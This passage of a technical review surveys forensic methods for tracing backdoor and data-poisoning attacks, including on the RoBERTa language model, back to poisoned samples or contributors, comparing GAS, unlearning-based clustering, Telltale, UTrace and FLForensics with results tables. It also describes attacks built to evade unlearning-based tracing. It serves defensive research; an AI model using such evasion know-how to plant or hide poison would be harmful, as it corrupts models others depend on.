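GAS(z, e) = Σᵢ ηᵢ [∇ℓ(θᵢ, e) · ∇ℓ(θᵢ, z)] / [‖∇ℓ(θᵢ, e)‖ ‖∇ℓ(θᵢ, z)‖]

Dividing by the length of the event's gradient affects the ranking only when scores are summed across several checkpoints, because at a single checkpoint every sample shares that factor. The event's gradient tends to be longest early in training and at checkpoints where the model does not yet give the attacker's output. Without the division, a few such checkpoints could dominate the sum.

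Normalising improved all four scores on the frogs, airplanes and zeros. The area under the precision-recall curve increased up to 25-fold, and the top five samples were consistently zeros. Since the area cannot exceed 1, one that increased 25-fold must have started at 0.04 or less, compared with roughly 0.015 for a random ranking. GAS was by far the best normalised score.

A single cosine similarity over the whole gradient can still obscure similarities between the poison and the event, because some layers have much larger gradients than others. In one image network, the first and last layers contained 0.04% of the parameters but accounted for more than half of the length of the event's gradient. The layer-by-layer variant, GAS-L, computes the cosine similarity between the sample's and the event's gradients separately for each layer and adds up the results, so that agreement in a middle layer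 counts as much as agreement in the last one.

### Results on speech, images and text

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested the scores on four published attacks. In each trial, they gave every method an input that the attack had successfully targeted, just as an investigator would start with a known attack event.

- **Speech backdoor:** a short burst of white noise at the start of a recording makes the model hear a spoken digit as the next one up. There were 3,000 clean recordings and between 21 and 28 poisoned ones for each pair of digits.
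- **Image backdoor:** the trigger is one altered pixel, four altered pixels or a faint noise pattern over the whole picture. The networks separated two CIFAR-10 classes, and 150 of the 10,000 training images were poisoned.
- **Image poisoning:** a clean-label attack surrounds one target image with 50 poisons in the network's internal representation. The training set had 25,000 images, and the network was already trained on other classes.
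- **Text poisoning:** 50 altered phrases among more than 67,000 clean ones make RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters, misjudge whether one short film review is positive or negative.

The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, averaged over the class pairs, triggers or reviews in each test.

| Score | Speech backdoor | Image backdoor | Image poisoning | Text poisoning |
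|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Random ranking | 0.01 | 0.02 | <0.01 | <0.01 |
| Representer points | 0.09 | 0.03 | 0.02 | <0.01 |
| Influence functions | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.11 | <0.01 |
| TracIn | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.08 |
| TracInCP | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| GAS | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| GAS-L | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 1.00 |

The text result is the most impressive because the poison was so rare. In 79 of 80 trials, GAS-L ranked all 50 poisoned phrases above every clean one. On image poisoning, Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried a defence built for that attack. The defence flags images whose nearest neighbours have a different label, and it scored only 0.09 because it also flagged many clean images.

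Some results were weaker than these averages. When a single pixel made the model mistake airplanes for birds, GAS reached 0.74 and GAS-L 0.81, and the results varied considerably between trained networks. A real investigator has only one model from one training run, so they can't average a poor result with others.

In the image poisoning test, GAS scored between 0.73 and 0.91 as the number of poisons rose from 40 to 400, with no clear trend, while TracInCP never exceeded 0.50. In a harder version of the image backdoor, Hammoudeh and Lowd weakened the trigger and poisoned 1,000 images. They then checked how well each method ranked only the 100 poisons to which it had given the lowest scores. GAS and GAS-L still found them reliably, while the older methods' performance fell almost to zero. This matters to an investigator who wants to find all the poisons, not just the most obvious ones.

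GAS takes about as long to run as TracInCP, because the extra divisions add little computation. On a single Nvidia Tesla K80, an old graphics processor, GAS took about 7.7 hours to score the RoBERTa training set against one event. Influence functions took 5.9 hours and representer points 28 minutes. Scoring several events together cut the time for GAS to about 2.5 hours per event, because the investigator can reuse the training gradients. Hammoudeh and Lowd rely on this reuse in FIT, their method for identifying which inputs an attacker targeted.

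### The training run and the finished model

TracInCP beat influence functions and representer points on three of the four attacks, mainly because of the low-loss penalty. A method that uses only the final model measures the poison's gradients after they have shrunk, while a method that uses checkpoints may measure them earlier, when the poison's loss was still high. Checkpoints also help against an attacker who designs poison whose gradients look harmless at the end of training, because those gradients must align with the event's at some point during training for the attack to work.

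Speech is the exception. Influence functions averaged 0.70 there and TracInCP 0.64, so following the training run is no guarantee of a better score.

More detail about the training run does not always help either. TracIn is closer to the theory than TracInCP because it counts a sample only at the steps that used it, yet it did worse on every attack. Hammoudeh and Lowd attribute this to the random order of the batches. In the test with the zeros, the poison's median loss varied by seven orders of magnitude within one pass through the data, so if two zeros were identical, the one used earlier would get far more credit. TracInCP measures all samples at the same checkpoints, so it gives identical samples the same score.

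To see what the checkpoints add once the low-loss penalty is gone, Hammoudeh and Lowd also computed GAS from only the first or only the last set of parameters. These are three of their ten comparisons:

| Attack event | First only | Last only | All checkpoints |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Car with one altered pixel, read as a dog | 0.04 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Bird read as a dog after image poisoning | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
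| Film review "a giggle a minute" | 0.45 | 0.95 | 1.00 |

Using all the checkpoints was best in all ten comparisons. In the image poisoning test, the initial parameters were more useful than the final ones, probably because the attacker designs that poison around the network's existing representation. In the other attacks, the final parameters were more useful. An investigator who does not know the attack cannot tell which single checkpoint to use, and different poisons in the same attack may have their greatest effect at different times.

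Even so, normalising seems to matter more than using every checkpoint. In all ten cases, GAS at the last checkpoint alone had a higher average than TracInCP with every checkpoint. For the review in the table, the figures were 0.95 and 0.02. GAS is therefore still useful to anyone who kept only the finished model, although they would lose some accuracy, especially on image poisoning.

### What normalising throws away

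The length of a gradient matters because it determines how far a sample moves the model in one step. In the example with gradients (4, 3) and (0.1, 0), a step on the clean sample lowers the event's loss 40 times as much as a step on the poison. Ideally, TracIn scores add up to the total drop in the event's loss, but GAS scores do not, so they can't be read as shares of responsibility. Hammoudeh and Lowd accept that large gradients have large effects, but object that the usual scores reflect almost nothing else.

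In an experiment with images of 1s and 7s, Koh and Liang left out the part of the formula that depends on a sample's loss, and many images whose deletion would have had almost no effect received high scores. Normalising removes much the same information, so it is a mistake when the goal is to predict what deleting one sample would do. Someone investigating a backdoor attack, though, wants to find the poisons even though deleting any one of them may do almost nothing.

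A better check is to delete whole groups of samples and retrain. Hammoudeh and Lowd did this with clean CIFAR-10 data, using test images that retrained networks misclassified 10% to 20% of the time. For each image, they removed the top-ranked samples, trained 20 new models on the rest and counted how often those models got the image wrong. At every removal percentage, removing samples by the normalised rankings caused at least as many errors on average as removing them by the original rankings. GAS therefore finds groups of samples that jointly support an output, even when there is no poison with an obvious pattern.

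Hammoudeh and Lowd also tried dividing only by the size of ∂ℓ/∂a, which removes the penalty but keeps the differences in ∂a/∂θ. This worked better than GAS on the handwritten zeros, with an area of 0.998, and about as well on the two backdoors. It did worse on text, and they suspect this is because the size of ∂a/∂θ varies too much in such a large model.

Normalising can raise a clean sample's score just as much as a poisoned one's. If a clean photograph of an airplane has a tiny gradient that happens to point the same way as the event's gradient, GAS scores it highly for that direction, even if the photograph hardly changed the model at any point. A high score is therefore a good reason to test whether the attack depends on a sample, but it does not show that someone planted the sample.

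## Grouping samples by gradient and testing each group by unlearning

An influence ranking orders samples by how suspicious they are, but an investigator still has to choose a cutoff and check whether the attack depends on the samples above it. Shan and colleagues do both by testing groups of samples. They split the training set in two and make the model unlearn one group. If the attack still works at least as well, they clear that group and split the rest again. When they can clear no more groups, they flag the remaining samples as poisoned.

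### From gradients to groups

The procedure starts with one gradient for each training sample x:

g(x) = ∇ℓ(F(x), NULL)

F is the trained model, and the gradient covers only the parameters of its last layer. NULL is an artificial label meaning "no knowledge learned", which gives every class the same probability (10% each on CIFAR-10). The gradient therefore describes how the last layer would change if the model became completely unsure about x. Samples with similar gradients should have had similar effects on the model.

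Using NULL instead of the sample's own label also avoids the low-loss penalty. With C classes, the part of g(x) for class k is (pₖ − 1/C) f(x), where pₖ is the probability the model gives class k and f(x) is again the second-to-last layer's output. If there are ten classes and the model gives a backdoor image's label a probability of 99.9%, that label's part of the gradient is 0.899 f(x) with NULL, compared with −0.001 f(x) with the image's own label.

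Shan and colleagues then divide the gradients into two groups with mini-batch k-means. This algorithm places two centres among the gradients, assigns each sample to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its samples, and repeats. Because it works on small batches, it can run on several machines at once. Ideally, one group contains only clean samples, and the other contains all the poison along with the remaining clean samples.

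### One round of unlearning

To test a group D₁ from the full training set D, Shan and colleagues fine-tune F by choosing the parameters θ that minimise

Σ ℓ(F(x), NULL) over x in D₁ + Σ ℓ(F(x), y) over (x, y) in D ∖ D₁

The first sum makes the model unsure about the group, and the second keeps it accurate on everything else. If F⁻ is the fine-tuned model, they clear D₁ when the loss on the attack event does not rise:

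ℓ(F(xₐ), yₐ) ≥ ℓ(F⁻(xₐ), yₐ)

Every test starts from the original model and the full training set, including samples already cleared, so errors from one round of unlearning do not carry over into the next.

In the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10, all 50,000 images are under suspicion at first, and the event's loss is 0.09. Suppose k-means puts 25,000 clean images in one group and everything else in the other. Unlearning a clean group lowered the loss to 0.02 on average, while unlearning a poisoned group raised it to 6.91. The investigator would therefore clear the 25,000 clean images and split only the other 25,000 in the next round. The two losses are so far apart that even quite rough unlearning can give the right answer.

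The gap was just as clear for the clean-label attack Bullseye Polytope, although the model was less confident in the attacker's label before unlearning. The event's loss started at 0.61. It fell to 0.39 after unlearning an innocent group but rose to 8.81 after unlearning a poisoned one. These losses correspond to probabilities of about 54%, 68% and 0.015% for the attacker's label.

### Why clearing is easier than accusing

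Clearing a group of samples is easier than measuring how much one backdoor image contributes to an attack, which requires separating its effect from those of thousands of others. The investigator only needs to check that the attack is just as strong without the group. The model learns something from poisoned data that it does not learn from clean data, so removing clean data should not weaken the attack, however much each poisoned sample contributes.

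Shan and colleagues back this up with a proof. Let α be the clean share of the training data, and suppose training finds the model that minimises α L_clean + (1 − α) L_poison, where the two L's are the average losses on clean and poisoned inputs. Let α⁻ be the clean share after removing a group. Since F and F⁻ are each the best model for their own mixture,

(α − α⁻) (L_poison(F) − L_poison(F⁻)) ≥ 0

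If removing the group lowers the poison loss, the second bracket is positive, so α⁻ cannot be larger than α, which means the remaining data must contain at least as high a share of poison as before. If the two losses are equal, nothing follows from the inequality, but the procedure still clears the group.

The proof assumes perfect training on unlimited data. A second version, for training on a finite sample, requires a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks do not have. Both versions concern the average loss over many attack inputs, but an investigator may have only one.

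Even when the proof applies, a group that passes the test can contain poison. If 10% of the training set is poison, a group with 2% poison can pass, because removing it raises the proportion of poison in the remaining data. The procedure therefore relies on k-means to keep poison out of the groups it clears. Shan and colleagues write that in practice the less responsible group always contained only clean data. That can't be strictly true, because their procedure missed up to 3.2% of the poison, and it misses a poisoned sample only if some round clears it.

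### When the poison is in both groups

K-means may also split the poisoned samples evenly between two groups. If an investigator deleted one group, containing 2,500 of the 5,000 backdoor images, and retrained, the other 2,500 would probably keep the attack working, and the test would wrongly classify the deleted group as clean.

Unlearning towards NULL is less vulnerable to this. Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024), in *UTrace*, a paper on tracing poison to the people who contributed it, work out what should happen if the trigger never appears in clean data. Let p be the model's probability for the attacker's label, and let r be the fraction of the poison in the unlearned group. After unlearning, the probability should be

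p + r (1/C − p)

If there are ten classes, p is 0.99 and the group contains half the poison, the probability falls to 0.545 and the event's loss rises from 0.01 to 0.61. Unlearning turns the 2,500 images into examples of the trigger that contradict the attacker's label, whereas deletion only removes them. Even a group with 1% of the poison would nearly double the loss, from 0.010 to 0.019.

The formula also shows that the test is weak when the model is unsure about the attacker's label. With a p of 0.2, unlearning 1% of the poison raises the loss only from 1.609 to 1.614, and random variation in the fine-tuning could easily hide a change that small. Rose and colleagues conclude that the test may fail if the group contains too little of the poison or if the model's probabilities on poisoned inputs are nearly equal. They also describe attacks that evade this kind of unlearning.

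The analysis leaves out the learning process and does not fully match the measurements. The formula predicts that unlearning all the poison will leave a probability of 10% on CIFAR-10, a loss of 2.3, but the measured loss was 6.91. The model probably went back to recognising the object in the picture, which it had learned from clean images, instead of becoming equally unsure about every class. The higher loss makes a poisoned group easier to spot than the formula predicts.

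### Tests on nine attack tasks

Shan and colleagues tested the procedure on nine tasks, drawn from six attacks and five datasets. For each task they traced 1,000 successful attack events, usually 100 for each of ten target labels. Trojan is a dirty-label backdoor whose trigger the attacker optimises to be more effective. The malware backdoor is a clean-label attack whose trigger consists of 128 features that a classifier associates with harmless software. The physical backdoor in the table is the eyeglasses attack on a face recognition model.

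| Attack | Dataset | Share of poison | Precision | Recall | Minutes |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadNets | CIFAR-10 | 10% | 99.5% | 98.9% | 11.2 |
| BadNets | ImageNet | 10% | 99.1% | 99.1% | 142.5 |
| Trojan | VGGFace | 10% | 99.8% | 99.9% | 208.9 |
| Physical backdoor | Wenger Face | 10% | 99.5% | 97.1% | 2.1 |
| Bullseye Polytope | CIFAR-10 | 0.01% | 98.4% | 96.8% | 19.2 |
| Bullseye Polytope | ImageNet | 0.01% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 202.0 |
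| Gradient matching | CIFAR-10 | 1% | 99.7% | 96.8% | 21.4 |
| Gradient matching | ImageNet | 1% | 99.1% | 97.9% | 194.3 |
| Malware backdoor | EMBER | 1% | 99.2% | 98.2% | 57.7 |

These are very good results, though they come from the team that designed the procedure. The most impressive is Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-10, because 0.01% of 50,000 images is only five. The averages correspond to about one missed image every six investigations and one clean image wrongly flagged every twelve or thirteen investigations.

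The dirty-label tests are less demanding. With 10% of the images poisoned, the poison forms a large group with similar gradients, and an investigator who accused images at random would be right one time in ten. Later work often uses less poison. *Delta-Influence* (2024) presents a method for finding and unlearning poison, and tests it with 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned and, for most attacks, 0.25% of CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. The clean-label results suggest that the procedure can handle such small shares, but they don't show how well it would find a dirty-label backdoor at those levels.

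On CIFAR-10, the procedure took an average of 3.2 rounds for BadNets and 10.7 for Bullseye Polytope. Shan and colleagues attribute the difference to clean-label poison lying closer to clean data, in the gaps between clean clusters. The rarity of the poison may explain most of the difference. If each round cleared half the suspects, it would take 3.3 rounds to narrow them down to a tenth of the data, as for BadNets, and 13.3 to narrow them down to one ten-thousandth, as for Bullseye Polytope, which is more than the 10.7 it took.

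On one machine with a single Nvidia Titan X graphics processor, running times ranged from 2 minutes for 762 face photographs to 209 minutes for 2.6 million. Clustering accounted for 83% of the longest run, and spreading the work over five machines shortened it to 49.5 minutes. For the largest models, the team used a random 1% of the last layer's parameters. On ImageNet, varying this share from 0.1% to 5% changed precision and recall by at most 0.3 percentage points.

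The first round can also indicate that an error was unrelated to poisoning. An ordinary mistake or an evasion attack depends on the fine detail of the model's loss, so Shan and colleagues expect that unlearning any large part of the training set will disturb it. If they can't clear either group in the first round, they stop and conclude that poisoning was not the cause. They tested this on 100 ordinary mistakes for each dataset and 100 inputs from each of four evasion attacks, and never attributed any of them to poisoning.

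### Older defences as tracing tools

Shan and colleagues also adapted four existing defences to see whether tracing needed a new method. Two of them, Spectral Signatures and Neural Cleanse, were designed for backdoors. Spectral Signatures looks for unusual patterns in how the network represents its training data. Neural Cleanse tries to reconstruct the trigger, and the team then searched for training samples that activated the network in a similar way.

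Spectral Signatures and Neural Cleanse both did well on BadNets and Trojan, with precision between 91.1% and 98.7%, but failed on the eyeglasses and malware backdoors. Spectral Signatures had a precision of 43.2% on the eyeglasses and 2.1% on the malware. Neural Cleanse found no trigger in either case, so it caught none of the poison.

For the clean-label attacks without a trigger, the team adapted Deep k-NN, which compares a sample's label with those of its nearest neighbours, and a method that detects outliers by distance. The two methods' precision ranged from 34.5% to 57.9% and their recall from 42.8% to 79.6%.

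Shan and colleagues compare this to random guessing, which is too harsh. Random guessing on Bullseye Polytope would have a precision of 0.01%, while Deep k-NN reached 36.1% on CIFAR-10 with a recall of 74.3%. At those rates, it would find about four of the five poisons and wrongly flag six or seven clean images. Someone cleaning a dataset might accept losing those images, but the result would be a poor basis for accusing a supplier.

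The comparison is also somewhat uneven because none of the four tools uses the attack event. Influence functions do use it, but they stayed below 69% on the CIFAR-10 backdoor, and the team gave up on them on ImageNet after 15 days of computation on four GPUs.

### Poison that did little

Recall was lowest for the eyeglasses, Bullseye Polytope and gradient matching attacks. Shan and colleagues suspected that many of the missed samples had contributed little to the attack. Photographs of real glasses vary more than copies of a digital trigger, and their gradients were more spread out. On a normalised scale, the poisoned gradients were on average 0.39 from their centre for the eyeglasses and 0.09 for Trojan.

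The removal test on the eyeglasses supports their explanation, since removing the missed photographs weakened the attack much less than removing the same number of random ones. But the dataset has only 762 photographs, 10% of them poisoned, so a recall of 97.1% means each investigation missed only about two poisoned ones.

For Bullseye Polytope, they varied how much the attacker could change each pixel, assuming that larger changes would move more of the poison to where the attacker wanted it.

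| Maximum change per pixel | Attack success | Precision | Recall |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1% | 29.2% | 99.4% | 94.9% |
| 3% | 86.1% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| 5% | 93.7% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| 9% | 97.6% | 99.1% | 99.4% |

Recall rose along with the attack's success, as predicted. However, larger changes to the poisoned images might also make them easier to separate from clean ones, whether or not the changes helped the attack, so this result is weaker evidence than the removal test.

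Ineffective poison can still be easy to trace. Yang and colleagues found that a gradient-matching attack could succeed with only 8% of its poison when they trained a network from scratch, yet Shan and colleagues identified 96.8% of the poison in such an attack. Most of the unnecessary images must have been similar enough to the rest of the poison for k-means to put them in the same cluster.

Missed samples may matter more to someone who wants to repair the model. Shan and colleagues removed the missed photographs and left the rest of the poison in place, whereas an owner would remove the poison they had found and retrain with the missed samples still in the data. Schoepf (2024) warns in *Potion*, a paper on removing triggers from trained models, that the remaining poison can then bring the trigger back. The 55 or so images that the procedure missed on the CIFAR-10 backdoor may each have contributed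 almost nothing while thousands of others were present, but together they might be enough to teach a new model the trigger.

### PIFC-CLD

Abomakhleb, Abd Jalil and colleagues (2026), in *PIFC-CLD*, propose a simpler version for clean-label attacks that doesn't use gradients or unlearning. They take the training images from the class that the model wrongly predicted for the attack input xₐ, compute the network's representation f(x) of each image, and split the images into two groups with k-means. They then compare how far each group's centre is from f(xₐ) and flag one group as poisoned.

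Clustering f(x) directly changes Shan and colleagues' method much less than leaving out the unlearning test does, because the last-layer gradient in their method is f(x) multiplied by factors that depend on the model's output. Without the unlearning test, the method always labels some of the training data as poison, even if all of it is clean. The method also depends on poison lying near the target in the network's representation. Bullseye Polytope places poison there, but gradient matching does not necessarily do so.

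Abomakhleb and colleagues report 99% precision and 95% recall on CIFAR-10. There are several reasons to doubt these figures:

- The explanation and one formula accuse the group nearer to the attack input, but the printed algorithm accuses the farther one.
- The recall at the same settings is 95% in the abstract and at least 99% in the results.
- They poisoned 10% or 20% of the training data. If that means the whole training set, 10% is 5,000 images, as many as CIFAR-10 has in an entire class.
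- The formulas cluster only the k training images nearest to the attack input. With k at 25, the method can accuse at most 25 images, so it could not find 95% of 5,000.
- The poisoned model's accuracy on clean images was only 36.7%. Bullseye Polytope normally does little damage to overall accuracy, and Shan and colleagues' model was still 93.0% accurate under the same attack.

They tested one attack on one dataset and relied on published figures for Deep k-NN instead of running it. They also did not run Shan and colleagues' procedure, so their results do not replicate it or show that an investigator can safely skip the unlearning test.

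## Keeping records during training and tracing the contributor

An investigator who starts after a failure can use only what the trainer kept. Computing influence scores such as GAS and testing groups of training data by unlearning them both require the training set. By then, contributors may have deleted their data, or they may never have shared it in readable form. A trainer can prepare by recording information about each sample or contributor during training.

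Recording everything during training would take too much storage. ResNet-18, a common image network, has about 11 million parameters, so one sample's gradient takes up about 44 megabytes at four bytes per parameter. The gradients of all 50,000 CIFAR-10 images would take up 2.2 terabytes at a single checkpoint. The trainer therefore has to decide what to keep before anyone knows what the attack will look like.

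### Logging what each sample changed

*PoisonSpot* (Hailemariam and Eshete, 2025) records how individual training samples affect parameter updates over time. The method borrows from dynamic taint tracking, a software-security technique that marks untrusted input and tracks its effects through a running program, and treats training samples as the untrusted input. It uses the recorded history to attribute poisoning to particular samples, then flags the riskiest ones so that the trainer can reject them.

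A log kept during training preserves information about how much each sample contributed to an update. The final parameters don't show this because each training step uses the average gradient of a whole batch. The log also records the poison's gradients before they shrink. Hailemariam and Eshete designed the system for clean-label backdoors.

### Following each sample's loss

A record of each sample's loss at each epoch is far smaller, taking up 24 megabytes for 50,000 images and 120 epochs. *Try to Poison My Deep Learning Data?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses this record in Telltale, a method for companies that collect data from many contributors and sell it to people who train models. Telltale works without an attack event, so the seller can run it before delivering the data, but it cannot link a flagged sample to a particular failure.

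No simple rule about the loss works for every attack. In an ordinary backdoor, the poisoned images had a lower loss than the clean ones throughout training. In a partial backdoor, where the trigger works only on images from one chosen class, the two overlapped and the poison often had the higher loss. With *Narcissus* poison, the loss was always higher than for clean images. Telltale therefore looks at the whole pattern of each sample's losses:

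1. Train the model until its loss on held-out data levels off, then continue for a set number of epochs. Discard the losses from before that point.
2. Compress each remaining series of losses with an LSTM encoder, a neural network designed for sequences, to reduce noise.
3. Apply a Fourier transform, which rewrites a series as a sum of waves, and keep the amplitude and phase of each wave.
4. Group the results with DBSCAN, a clustering algorithm that looks for dense regions and does not need to know the number of clusters in advance.

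The third step transforms the data into the frequency domain. Two samples can have the same average loss even if one fluctuates quickly and the other slowly, but the amplitudes of their component waves will differ. The transform is reversible, so it adds no information, but it changes which samples the clustering algorithm treats as close together. Because the transform acts on the encoder's output rather than the losses, its frequencies have no obvious meaning in terms of epochs.

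Telltale performs much worse without the transform. On a backdoor with 1% poison, it then found 83.3% of the poison but also flagged 40.1% of the clean images. Discarding the early losses also helps. With the full series, Telltale found 84% of the *Narcissus* poison instead of 96%, and wrongly flagged seven times as many clean images.

The table shows the main results on CIFAR-10. Blend lays a faint picture over the image, WaNet warps the image slightly, and ISSBA adds noise that people cannot see.

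| Attack | Share of poison | Poison found | Clean images flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| BadNets | 1% | 99.90% | 0.17% |
| Blend | 1% | 99.75% | 0.14% |
| WaNet | 5% | 97.32% | 0.22% |
| ISSBA | 1% | 97.20% | 0.23% |
| Partial backdoor | 1% | 97.35% | 0.31% |
| *Narcissus* | 0.05% | 96.00% | 0.61% |
| No attack | 0% | – | 1.24% |

Gao and colleagues also found all the poison in a model that estimates people's ages, where the attacker had changed the recorded age to 50. That is unusual, since most methods for detecting poison only work on classifiers. On clean CIFAR-10 data, Telltale flagged 1.24% of the images, while ASSET, a rival defence that needs a set of images known to be clean, flagged 37%.

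These figures are good enough for cleaning a dataset, but not for accusing anyone. Telltale would find 24 of the 25 *Narcissus* poisons, but it would also flag about 305 clean images, which would make up 93% of all the images flagged. On a dataset with no poison, it would flag about 620 images.

The model misclassified 61 of the 104 clean images that Telltale flagged in the WaNet test, so difficult or unusual images are more likely to be flagged by mistake. Telltale also missed 67 poisoned samples. Many of these were harmless, as in the tests by Shan and colleagues, since 40 did not produce the attacker's label. The other 27 did, so the claim by Gao and colleagues that the missed samples have no backdoor effect is too strong.

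### Counting flagged samples by contributor

A trainer who knows where each sample came from can count the flagged samples from each contributor. Suppose ten contributors each supplied 5,000 of the CIFAR-10 images, and one of them planted all 25 *Narcissus* poisons. At the rates in the table, Telltale would flag about 30 clean images from each contributor, plus 24 poisoned ones from the attacker. The attacker's total of about 54 would stand out from the others' totals of about 30, even though most of the flags are wrong.

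This works much less well when several contributors split the poisoned images among themselves. If five of them planted five images each, each would have about 35 flags, which could easily happen by chance. An honest contributor who supplies unusual photographs might well have more.

Jia and colleagues tried a simple version of this count with 100 participants, 20 of them malicious. They adapted Shan and colleagues' procedure and accused every participant whose share of flagged samples was above the overall share. On CIFAR-10, this caught all 20 malicious participants, but it also accused 10 of the 80 innocent ones under two attacks and 18 under a third. A better method has to score contributors directly and account for how innocent contributors differ.

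### UTrace and data that nobody can inspect

Rose and colleagues designed UTrace for cases where contributors keep their data secret even from the trainer. In secure multi-party computation, each contributor splits its data into pieces that look random and sends them to several servers, which can train a model together without any of them seeing the data. By the time someone notices a failure, the contributors may be unavailable or may have had to delete their data under privacy law. UTrace therefore stores gradients at selected checkpoints during training.

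To save space, it usually stores gradients only for the last layer or two. ResNet-18's last layer has 5,130 parameters when there are ten classes, so the gradients of 50,000 images take up about one gigabyte per checkpoint instead of 2.2 terabytes. UTrace then shortens each gradient further by multiplying it by a random matrix G with r rows, whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1/r. For any two gradients u and v,

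E[(Gu) · (Gv)] = u · v

where E is the average over random choices of G. The short versions therefore have the right inner product on average. With r at 100, one checkpoint would take up only 20 megabytes, plus the matrix. The price is noise: for two unrelated gradients of length 1, the typical error is about 1/√r, or 0.1 in this case. Rose and colleagues draw a new matrix at each checkpoint, so that one unlucky draw cannot distort the whole score.

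After a failure, the investigator computes the event's gradient at each stored checkpoint, shortens it with the same matrix, and obtains a GAS score for every sample without needing the training data. The contributor's score is the average of the k highest scores among its samples.

Averaging over all of a contributor's samples would hide a small amount of poison. Suppose a contributor has 5,000 samples, of which five are poisoned and score 0.9, while the rest average 0.1. The average is 0.1008, almost the same as an innocent contributor's 0.1. If only the k highest scores are averaged, with k set to 32 and the highest clean scores at about 0.3, the malicious contributor scores 0.39 and an innocent one 0.30. Rose and colleagues found that 32 worked well for several attacks on CIFAR-10 and that values below 16 worked worse. UTrace reveals only the contributors' scores, because sample scores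 might let someone work out whether a particular record was in the data.

To decide how high a score justifies an accusation, the researchers trained models on clean data and looked at the scores that contributors received for ordinary mistakes. They set the threshold so that it would accuse an innocent contributor only 0.1% of the time. They then compared UTrace with unlearning each contributor's data in turn, using ten contributors, of whom one to four were malicious. A subpopulation attack adds mislabelled images to make the model misread one subgroup of inputs. The table gives the percentage of malicious contributors that each method accused.

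| Attack and method | 1 malicious | 2 malicious | 3 malicious | 4 malicious |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| BadNets, UTrace | 99.8 | 99.4 | 99.0 | 95.5 |
| BadNets, unlearning | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Subpopulation, UTrace | 72.2 | 63.5 | 47.1 | 24.0 |
| Subpopulation, unlearning | 92.1 | 54.8 | 19.8 | 1.6 |
| Sleeper Agent, UTrace | 35.3 | 26.1 | 16.0 | 0.2 |
| Sleeper Agent, unlearning | 79.4 | 47.2 | 23.1 | 9.4 |
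| Gradient matching, UTrace | 50.0 | 18.8 | 1.4 | 0.0 |
| Gradient matching, unlearning | 25.0 | 8.3 | 1.4 | 0.0 |

Innocent contributors were fairly safe. UTrace never accused more than 0.1% of them in these tests, while unlearning accused up to 2.5% under BadNets.

Rose and colleagues describe UTrace as effective at low poisoning rates and against poison spread over several contributors, but these results only partly support this. The BadNets attack poisoned 5% of the data. The two clean-label attacks, Sleeper Agent and gradient matching, use much less poison, and UTrace missed at least half of the malicious contributors in both. UTrace also did worse on every attack when the poison was spread over more contributors. Unlearning has trouble with spread poison because of the group effect. A stored gradient doesn't depend on how many copies of the poison exist elsewhere, but each contributor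 has fewer poisoned samples to raise its score.

UTrace's ranking of contributors was more useful than its threshold for accusing them. In gradient matching attacks, the highest-ranked contributor was malicious in every trial, including those with four attackers, where no attacker passed the threshold. In those trials, an investigator would know whom to examine first but would not have enough evidence to accuse them.

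UTrace is much better than unlearning at tracing attacks designed to defeat unlearning. In one such attack, the attacker gives many backdoor images random labels, which lowers the model's confidence on images with the trigger. In another, the trigger shifts every class to a different one, so the attack works only if the model recognises the original object. Unlearning an innocent contributor's data damages that recognition and weakens the attack, which makes the contributor look responsible. When Rose and colleagues combined the two methods, unlearning identified a lone attacker 0.6% of the time and UTrace 99.8%.

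Secrecy makes the whole process slow. For CIFAR-10, preparing the stored gradients took 374 hours if the servers could rely on one another to follow the protocol and 1,372 hours if they could not. That is about half the time the unlearning method needed. On a local network, each investigation then took less than a minute in the first case and three to four minutes in the second. Over a simulated long-distance connection, it took nearly two hours and just over six hours, respectively.

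Rose and colleagues spaced the checkpoints evenly and warn that this may miss the period when the model learns the attack. They also warn of poison that works indirectly through the earlier layers. Storing only last-layer gradients would probably make such an attack even harder to trace.

### FLForensics and the updates that clients send

In federated learning, a server sends the shared model to the participants, called clients, and each client trains it on its own data. The clients send back their changes to the parameters, which the server combines to update the shared model. Because the server doesn't receive the training samples, it can investigate only the updates.

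FLForensics, the method of Jia and colleagues, stores the shared model and the clients' updates in selected rounds. After a failure, it gives client i the influence score

sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓ(θₜ, e) · gᵢₜ

where θₜ is the shared model in round t, gᵢₜ is the client's update and αₜ is the server's step size. This is TracIn's sum with a client's whole update in place of one sample's training step. A positive score means that the client's updates lowered the event's loss and so helped the attack. In their experiments, Jia and colleagues rescale every update to length 1, so sending larger updates does not change a client's score.

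An innocent client can also have a high score. If the attacker wants a fish misclassified as a dog, a client with mostly dog photographs will push the model towards predicting "dog" for almost anything. FLForensics separates such clients from attackers with a second score, s′ᵢ, which uses the same formula but replaces the misclassified input with random noise that has the attacker's label. The client with many dog photographs should score highly on both, while a malicious client should score highly only on the misclassified input.

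FLForensics then puts the two scores on the same scale and clusters the clients by them, using HDBSCAN, which is related to the algorithm in Telltale. Clusters with a positive average s are suspects. For each suspect cluster, FLForensics divides the average s′ by the average s, and labels the cluster malicious if this ratio is no higher than the ratio for all suspects combined.

Suppose 20 malicious clients average 2 for s and 0.2 for s′, while 10 innocent clients with many dogs in their data average 1 and 1.5. The combined ratio is (20 × 0.2 + 10 × 1.5) / (20 × 2 + 10 × 1) = 0.38. FLForensics classifies the first cluster as malicious because its ratio, 0.1, is below 0.38, and the second as innocent because its ratio, 1.5, is above it.

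A serious weakness of this threshold is that FLForensics will always produce an accusation if there are any suspect clusters, even if the failure was an ordinary mistake. The combined ratio is a weighted average of the clusters' ratios, so at least one suspect cluster will always be at or below it. Jia and colleagues offer a separate check, in which the investigator should conclude that the input was not part of an attack if s and s′ are similar in every suspect cluster. Anyone who uses the method as evidence would need to run that check first.

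They also prove that a malicious client's s is at least as high as that of an innocent client without many examples of the attacker's label, and that its gap s′ − s is no larger than any innocent client's. The proof makes these assumptions:

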